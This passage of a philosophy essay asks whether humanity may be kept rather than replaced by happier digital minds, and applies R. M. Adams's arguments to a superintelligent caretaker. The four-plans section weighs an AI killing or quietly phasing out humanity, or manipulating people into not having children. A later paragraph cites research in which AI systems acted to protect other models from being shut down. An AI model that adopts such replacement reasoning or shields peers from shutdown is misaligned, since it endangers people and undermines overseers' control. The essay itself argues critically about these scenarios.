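The example of the society is weaker evidence about replacement than it seems, because nothing takes that society's place if it dies out, whereas Faggella promises a successor better than us. The Welsh example is closer to Faggella's case. Many people would be sorry to see Welsh disappear even if a richer literature in another language replaced it, and they would not think their regret foolish.

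Adams claims only that his preference is permissible. His argument doesn't show that someone who would rather have the more excellent species is mistaken, but it is a reply to those who say that a good person *must* want humanity to give way to something better.

A successionist could also ask what Adams wants to preserve, since human beings have never stopped changing. Vox points out that farming reshaped our jaws. Adams suggests an answer when he speaks of favouring both the preservation of a civilisation and its internal development. Welsh has changed a great deal since the Middle Ages and is still Welsh. Our descendants might live for centuries or think much faster than we do and still have families, jokes and long friendships. At some point, though, they might have so little of what we love about human life that the change would amount to replacement. Adams makes a similar point about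 individuals when he says that a possible life can be mine and still be too different to matter to me. The line is no easier to draw for a species than for an individual.

### Why people do not trade up

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist political philosopher, defended a similar preference more systematically. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something of greater value. Suppose a museum could melt down a fine bronze statue and cast a slightly finer one from the metal. If all that matters is how much beauty there is, the museum should do it. Cohen thinks we can value something as the particular valuable thing it is, and not merely for the value it contains. We can also value something because of its special relation to us, as we might a grandmother's ring.

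Consequentialists can accommodate many of these cases. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that they can count a thing's historical significance as part of its value. The old statue might then be more valuable than the new one. This seems a reasonable account of the statue, and the same reasoning would add to humanity's value, since humanity has a long history. But enough happy digital minds could still outweigh humanity.

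Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, explains the bias psychologically. We become attached to things in our lives, and breaking these attachments is painful, which gives us a reason to favour what someone is attached to. This is plausible for a ring, but it gives humanity less protection than Adams would want. If each generation cared a little less about having successors like itself, the last one might feel no pain, and this reason for continuing would have disappeared. Many of us would think the lack of pain made that prospect worse.

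Philosophers of love have discussed a similar problem about individuals. Hardly anyone who loves a friend for his warmth and humour would exchange him for someone warmer and funnier, although it may seem that they should be willing to. There are two well-known explanations of why they wouldn't.

In *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999), David Velleman followed Immanuel Kant's distinction between price and dignity. We may accept an equivalent in exchange for something with a price, but a person has dignity, a value we cannot respond to properly by comparing it with other people's. Velleman thought that love is a vivid awareness of this value in someone. Niko Kolodny objected in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) that if every person has the same dignity, dignity can't explain why I love my daughter and not the girl next door. He thought my reason for loving her is our relationship, so a cleverer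 girl who was not my daughter could not take her place.

Both explanations show why we should not exchange the people we love for better-off ones, but not that the human race should continue. If digital minds are persons, they have dignity too, so Velleman's account would forbid us to trade existing people for them or them for us. It does not cover the choice of whom to create. Kolodny's account gives us reason to care about our children and perhaps our grandchildren, but it does not extend to people who will be born in 500 years, because nobody now alive has a relationship with them.

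To reach those people, we have to be able to love humanity as something that outlasts its individual members, as people love a language or a city. Someone who plants an oak avenue in a village, for example, may care very much that there will be villagers to walk along it, without caring who they are. But this love is less familiar than a parent's, and people who lack it do not seem to be missing anything as basic as parental love.

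### Is it only bias towards our own kind?

According to Vox, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over. Singer made the word famous in 1975, defining it as a bias for the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether favouring humans over digital minds of equal moral standing would be like believing in racial supremacy.

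The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected this comparison in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published posthumously in 2006. University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice* quotes him as saying that the charge of prejudice rests on a deep misconception that involves projecting human attitudes onto the universe. Williams thought that the universe has no point of view from which human beings are either important or unimportant. We give special weight to other human beings because they matter to us, and we are the ones deciding what to do, not because we think they matter most to the cosmos.

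Williams imagined benevolent aliens who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies, and who decide that they need to painlessly rid us of some of our cultural peculiarities. He doubted that principle would require us to join them, and thought the only question left might be which side you are on. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) raises the same question about aliens who attack us, but that case is too easy, since anyone may resist an unjust attack. Williams's aliens mean well, as the successors in Faggella's argument are supposed to.

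Williams's point about the universe counts most clearly against Sutton, who asks us to take the universe's point of view, and against Faggella, who according to Vox wants us to ask "the cosmic questions". It is weaker against Singer. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of notes on the lecture, observes that critics of human privilege do not need a cosmic point of view. A person can judge, from a human point of view, that a pig's pain matters as much as a child's. Similarly, Shulman and Bostrom's digital minds would not need the universe to care about them, because their lives would be good for *them*.

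The question of which side one is on also has an ugly history, since people have asked it in race riots and wars of conquest. Savulescu, who argued that parents should choose the child with the best prospects, complains that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against both complaints. Williams had pointed out that racists seldom offer a person's colour as a sufficient reason, and usually make up something else, such as a lack of intelligence. By contrast, people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason for helping someone, and don't feel they have to add anything.

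This is a real difference, but a racist who stopped making excuses would still be a racist. A better defence of Adams would distinguish between wanting something to survive and treating outsiders as if they mattered less. Paying for Welsh-language schools isn't bigotry, but turning English patients away from a Welsh hospital would be. Adams's preference is of the first kind, because it concerns which beings will exist in the future. It does not justify torturing or enslaving digital minds that already exist, or ignoring their needs.

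The distinction does not entirely remove the difficulty, because white supremacists also say that they only want their race to survive. But they usually treat other people as inferior too. It is also hard to see what would be lost if human skin colours gradually blended, since people of every colour can have the same friendships, languages and music. If humanity disappeared, what Adams calls the "subtle, and sometimes bittersweet" values of human life would disappear too, unless our successors shared them, in which case there would be less reason to object.

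### How much would it cost to keep us?

Neither Cohen nor Adams says that we should keep what we love no matter what we must give up. A review of Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes his bias as non-absolute. His view is most persuasive when the replacement would be only somewhat better, but Shulman and Bostrom discuss vastly greater welfare. If human survival meant that no digital mind could ever have a good life, the preference for humanity would be much harder to defend.

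But we probably do not have to choose between humans and digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources: all to humans, all to digital super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to the super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. By total utilitarian standards, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. It may also be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, because an economy run by digital minds would be so much richer than ours that 0.01% of it would be a fortune.

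This split seems a very good deal for someone unsure which side is right, but a convinced total utilitarian would still see a large loss. If the resources could support a quadrillion digital lives, 0.01% of those resources could support 100 billion, almost as many as all the humans ever born. So the split depends on the utilitarian being willing to compromise, or on Adams being right that we may give up a great deal of value for what we love.

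It would also be hard to maintain. Once digital minds greatly outnumbered us, equal votes would give them control of taxes and property, and an equal basic income would have to fall below what a human needs to live. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if humans could copy themselves at will, we would probably limit copying or make the copies share a vote, so similar rules for digital minds need not be discriminatory. They also suggest designing most digital minds to want the arrangement to continue, though they recognise that many people would object to engineering a child's preferences for its parents' benefit. People who are uneasy about machines designed to enjoy serving us may feel the same about this proposal.

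## Does Adams's argument apply to a superintelligence with humans in its care?

Adams's God chooses a world before anyone in it exists, whereas a superintelligence would take charge of a world that already contains about 8 billion people. A benevolent superintelligence might be powerful enough to direct the earth's resources and able to make digital minds with better lives than ours. If it looked after us and did not make them, a critic could say that it had settled for less than the best.

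Adams wrote nothing about this case, and philosophers do not seem to have applied his argument to it in print. But there is some precedent for reasoning from theology to AI. *A Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem*, a presentation based on a 2024 conference paper, frames worries about AI safety in theological terms, partly because theologians have been thinking about omniscience for centuries. That is a fair reason to borrow from them where God and a superintelligence are alike.

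### Creator and caretaker

Adams begins from the premise that God can only wrong someone God has made. This premise does not hold for a superintelligence, which could wrong people it did not make.

Two of his other premises still seem to hold. Nobody can wrong a merely possible being, and a choice that was the best available for someone does not normally wrong them. But the second premise now applies to far fewer choices. If a creature could not have existed in any happier world, God's choice did not make it worse off. If a superintelligence leaves a living woman with a lifetime happiness of 60 when it could have raised it to 70, she is worse off, because she would have existed either way.

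The argument therefore applies much better to beings a superintelligence might create than to people who already exist. Future human generations fall in between. They could not complain about a policy if they owed their worthwhile lives to it, but from birth onwards they could complain about how the superintelligence treated them.

A superintelligence would also have less authority over us than Adams's God, because we would not belong to it as, in Adams's view, we belong to God. It would therefore have less right to impose burdens on us for the sake of what it loves. A believer might see it as another creature with a duty to respect God's purposes for human life.

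A superintelligent caretaker is in some ways easier to defend than God. It would not have to be perfect, so it could be enough that its choice was permissible. Kraay objected that before creation there is nobody with whom God could have a special connection, but a superintelligence could have such connections with us. People would have built it, taught it and relied on it, and it might have made them promises. These connections would be with people who already exist, though, so they would give it little reason to care whether there are human beings in 500 years.

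### Four plans

Suppose the superintelligence must choose among four plans. The numbers stand for lifetime welfare. For simplicity, they cover only the people alive now and the next generation, whether human or digital.

- **Keep:** it looks after the 8 billion people alive now and 8 billion descendants, who all have lives at 70.
- **Kill:** it painlessly kills everyone, when they have had 30 on average, and makes 80 billion digital minds with lives at 90.
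- **Fade:** people live out their lives at 70 but have no children, and then it makes the same 80 billion minds.
- **Share:** people alive now and their 8 billion descendants have lives at 63, and the remaining resources support 60 billion digital minds at 90.

| Plan | Each living human | Next generation | Total welfare (billions) | Who can complain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 70 | 8 billion humans at 70 | 1,120 | No one |
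| Kill | 30 | 80 billion minds at 90 | 7,440 | Every living human |
| Fade | 70 | 80 billion minds at 90 | 7,760 | Perhaps no one |
| Share | 63 | 8 billion humans at 63, 60 billion minds at 90 | 6,408 | Perhaps living humans |

Adams's argument applies most easily to the minds that the superintelligence doesn't make under Keep. They have no complaint, since they never exist, although total utilitarians would rank Keep last by a wide margin.

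Kill is different because its victims exist and each loses 40. They also have a right not to be killed, regardless of how much they lose. Adams holds that even the best total outcome does not excuse an injustice to individuals.

Total utilitarians can also object to Kill, since Fade produces 320 billion more units of welfare, the amount the victims lose at 40 each. But that figure is right only if the digital minds lose nothing by waiting for us to die. If the delay meant that 4 billion of the 80 billion were never made, 360 billion units would be lost, and Kill would produce more welfare than Fade. Most people would want an objection to killing everyone that doesn't depend on how many digital minds the delay prevents.

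In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests a possible firmer objection. "Clippy" is the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips, and kills us for our atoms. Carlsmith points out that a total utilitarian with enough power would do much the same, to turn our atoms into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. He thinks both lack niceness, meaning that they don't give other agents' preferences some weight in their own right. If you woke up among aliens and were strong enough to kill them all, their wish not to die would be a reason to spare them.

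Carlsmith does not conclude that only preferences matter, because he thinks that view has trouble handling cases such as sadists and merely possible people. The niceness he describes is directed at agents one actually meets, which fits well with Adams's claim that the moral community consists of actual beings.

### Replacement without victims

It is much harder to say what is wrong with Fade, because everyone alive has a long, good life and the only humans who miss out are children who are never conceived.

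Fade does have victims if the superintelligence brings it about by force or trickery. If it secretly made people infertile, or manipulated them into not wanting children, it would wrong them however happy they were. This matters a great deal in practice, because 8 billion people are unlikely to give up having children without some pressure. But suppose they did, freely and with a clear understanding of what would follow.

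Carlsmith separates two fears about powerful AI that people often treat as one: that it will kill us and take our property, and that its values rather than ours will shape the future. We have very firm norms against killing and theft, but he thinks it is much less clear what ordinary liberal norms imply about the second fear taken alone. He imagines a sect of friendly, law-abiding people who spend their own money on making paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, however pointless their hobby seemed. Fade seems to raise only the second fear, because the superintelligence waits until the last person has died and then uses what no human owns any more.

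Person-affecting ethics holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. This view does not count against Fade either, because living people have a welfare of 70 under both Fade and Keep. If only their welfare counts, Fade and Keep are equally good, Share is worse than both, and Kill is the worst.

Adams offers two reasons to prefer Keep. One is love for humanity, and the other comes from his example of a society that taxes everyone to raise enough children to sustain itself. If the society ended this practice, he says, it would not be unfair to the children who were never born. But a member who owes his existence to the practice would perhaps be unfair to the community if he demanded an end to it once it no longer suited him. Unlike the unborn children, the community exists, and Adams thinks it has an interest in perpetuating itself.

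This may give Fade a victim after all. Like the ungrateful member, a superintelligence would owe its existence to many generations of people who raised and taught their successors. But Adams says only "perhaps", and the charge of unfairness is weak if everyone agrees to stop. When the last members of a chess club vote to close it, it would be strange to say they have wronged the club. The community's interest seems to matter more when many people still want humanity to continue and the superintelligence's choice is what prevents it, for example if it refuses to help with the cost of raising children.

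If the agreement is unanimous, the main consideration left is love for humanity. That consideration allows a superintelligence to prefer Keep and to encourage people to have children, but it does not show that a superintelligence without this love would be doing wrong.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes a theory that would make the case against replacement stronger. On his view, an agent should add up everyone's wellbeing after multiplying each individual's by a number from 0 to 1, for how closely that individual is connected to the agent:

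$$S_u = \sum_i c_u(i) \cdot w(i)$$

Here *u* is the pattern of memories, values and relationships that makes the agent who it is, *w(i)* is the wellbeing of individual *i*, and *c<sub>u</sub>(i)* is how much of the pattern *i* carries. An egoist gives itself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. A utilitarian gives everyone 1. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie in between, and that a community has a pattern too, made up of its laws, history and mutual trust. So the mayor of Chicago should not sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels intense bliss, because the supercomputer has no connection with the city.

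The next generation has 560 billion units of welfare under Keep and 7,200 billion under Fade. With Hendrycks's weights, Keep is better if future humans are more than about 13 times as closely connected to our society as the digital minds. Hendrycks also divides the credit for any piece of information among all those who carry it. If a thousand identical minds carry information that nobody else does, each gets a thousandth of the credit, and together they count for no more than one of them would alone, so filling the world with copies of one blissful mind would achieve very little.

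This works well against copies, but less well against 80 billion varied minds that speak our languages and write new songs in our traditions. Their connection with us might be close enough to favour Fade. The rule about shared information also implies that a person who shares most of her beliefs and habits with her neighbours counts for less than an eccentric, which is hard to accept if both are equally happy.

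Adams's preference does not depend on such weights. A person can want Welsh culture to survive without being Welsh, and a superintelligence could likewise love humanity because human life is good, even if it does not regard us as part of itself.

### What living people can demand

Adams's two conditions excuse only the act of bringing someone into existence. A superintelligence did not bring us into existence, so it cannot answer our complaints by pointing out that we have lives worth living. Suppose it could cure malaria with almost no effort but did not. The people who died would have a serious complaint, because they already existed and the cure would have saved them.

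The superintelligence could not defend itself by appealing to grace either. Basinger objected to Adams that loving people regardless of merit does not settle how one should treat them. This objection is much stronger against a caretaker than against a creator, because the caretaker is choosing how to treat people who already exist and need its help.

The stakes for them could be enormous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies person-affecting ethics to the question of when to build one. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. With a successful superintelligence, medicine could keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If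 *x* is the probability that building it kills everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

$$(1 - x) \cdot 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom does not treat this as a recommendation to accept such risks. Few people would agree to a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, and his later models account for this kind of caution. They also account for safety research that makes the launch less dangerous over time. In many of these models, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

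Bostrom's paper is about whether and when to build a superintelligence, not what a superintelligence should do once it is in charge. He sets aside both digital minds and the value of future generations, so he does not compare anything like Keep with Fade. In his models, human extinction is bad because it kills the people now alive, and the loss of their possible descendants doesn't make it worse. He acknowledges that living people may care about future generations. If they do, a superintelligence that served only the living might still have to keep humanity going.

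His figures also suggest how much we could reasonably ask of a caretaker that was already safe. If it could give people 1,400 healthy years without much burden on anyone, but left them with 40, hardly anyone would call it benevolent.

There are limits to what people can demand, though. Adams thought it unreasonable for a creature to ask for better circumstances at another's expense, and this still applies when the creatures already exist. People can also turn down help. Carlsmith imagines Jim, who spends his evenings drinking in front of bad television and would get more pleasure from Mozart. A caretaker that reorganised Jim's evenings would be meddling. Carlsmith thinks we should help those whose values differ from ours on their own terms, at least when this requires little sacrifice.

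Adams's self-interest relation suggests a limit on how far a caretaker should transform people. Suppose Inês, a nurse whose well-being is at 70, could reach 95 if the superintelligence rebuilt her mind so that she no longer cared about her patients, her sister or the sea. She might still be the same person, but the new life would contain so little of what she cares about now that she would have hardly any reason to want it for her own sake. She has no complaint about missing the extra 25 points if the superintelligence leaves her as she is, but she would have a complaint if it transformed her against her will.

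Adams developed this idea for lives we could have had, so applying it to lives we could still have extends it. Others have reached similar conclusions about the future. Hendrycks distinguishes growth from self-betrayal, in which someone gives up so much of who they were that the later rewards hardly belong to them. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radically altering our minds to give us more pleasure could destroy our personal identity or other things we value about human nature. But over 1,400 years Inês might change just as much through small steps, each of which she welcomed. A caretaker would seem to do nothing wrong by helping her with each of them.

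One of Adams's remarks about God would excuse too much if applied to a caretaker. He says that God cannot have wronged you by withholding a better life if that life never bore any self-interest relation to yours while you were able to consider the question. Helen Keller was far too young to consider it when she caught her fever, but a doctor who had the cure and withheld it would surely have wronged her. Adams's view that an agent's goodness depends mainly on what is preferable before the act seems a better guide here.

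### Once the digital minds exist

Under Share, the superintelligence makes 60 billion digital minds. If it decided to make none, nobody could complain. But once the minds exist, they belong to the moral community as much as we do, if they have moral standing. Adams's argument doesn't imply that humans have a stronger claim because they existed first.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss two principles under which beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they are made of neurons or silicon and however they came into existence. They also expect economic pressure to delete "obsolete" digital minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. If a superintelligence may not kill us to make room for happier beings, then under these principles it presumably may not replace digital minds like ours either.

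Equal status does not settle how to divide resources, because a digital mind might benefit far more than a human from the same amount. People often think they may give priority to members of their own community, as states do when they spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would not always favour humans, because we might have closer ties to digital minds that work as our assistants and administrators than to strangers on the other side of the world.

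*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for giving digital people rights to own property, make contracts and perhaps sue humans. They might also need a right to leave certain conditions permanently, since someone could otherwise reload a saved copy of a mind that had objected to being reloaded. Because some rights could make it easier for digital people to take over, the paper also suggests minimum standards for the kinds of minds we allow to exist.

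Adams's argument is most useful to a caretaker before the minds exist. If their claims would crowd out ours, the superintelligence can make fewer of them, or none, without wronging anyone. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who thinks we have moral reason to oppose creating beings with much stronger claims than our own. The reason not to create miserable minds is stronger, because they would have a complaint about their own creation.

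This problem may arise gradually. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, included a question about digital minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. Respondents thought these would need breakthroughs that were unlikely within ten years of the first digital mind, and saw little commercial reason to build them. Large numbers of more ordinary digital minds could still have strong claims.

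Living humans might complain about Share because they get 63 when they could have had 70. Whether this wrongs them seems to depend on what they were entitled to. If the superintelligence seized their homes and farms to make room for data centres, their complaint would be strong. If it paid for the new minds with wealth it had created, and people were still far better off than before it arrived, it is harder to name a right it violated.

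### Could designers give a machine grace?

Even if a superintelligence is morally permitted to keep us, it might not want to. To want to, it would need something like what Adams calls grace, a love that does not depend on merit. A machine that only maximised total welfare could not have this kind of love, because it would always be comparing us with what it could make with the same resources.

This love could still be grace even if designers had put it there, because Adams's definition does not depend on where the love comes from. Parents' love for their children probably owes a good deal to evolution, and we do not think less of it for that.

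A remaining worry is that we would be shaping a mind for our own convenience, as the makers of willing servants do. Shulman and Bostrom give two partial replies. Programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default. They might also add a concern for humans with a "light touch", so that it caused no inner conflict and left the mind free to pursue its own affairs. Such a caretaker could have a proper sense of its own worth, which the robot butler Robo-Jeeves lacks.

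Hendrycks would rely on shared history. He compares the bond he wants with that between parents and a baby, who gets them to reorganise their lives despite being far less intelligent than they are. He thinks AI systems should build long, private relationships with particular people, so that harming those people would mean losing part of themselves. He considers it dangerous for a single model to serve hundreds of millions of users in the same way, because it has no deep tie to any of them.

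Like grace, this kind of love doesn't require the person loved to be especially excellent. But it depends on a relationship, so it would give little protection to newborn babies or to people who want nothing to do with AI. The attachments might also favour other machines, since a superintelligence might feel closer to the systems descended from it than to us. Hendrycks cites research in which AI systems acted to protect other models from being shut down.

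Yudkowsky doubts that AI will be nice by default. Carlsmith quotes him as thinking that niceness is specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and allows that he may be right. If he is, designers would have to work out how to make AI nice deliberately.

Competition could then remove it. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Carlsmith asks whether good values are at a disadvantage against "locust-like" values aimed only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A superintelligence that set aside a quarter of the earth for humans might lose ground to a rival that set aside nothing. If it could keep us comfortably on 0.01% of a much richer economy, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, the disadvantage would be very small.
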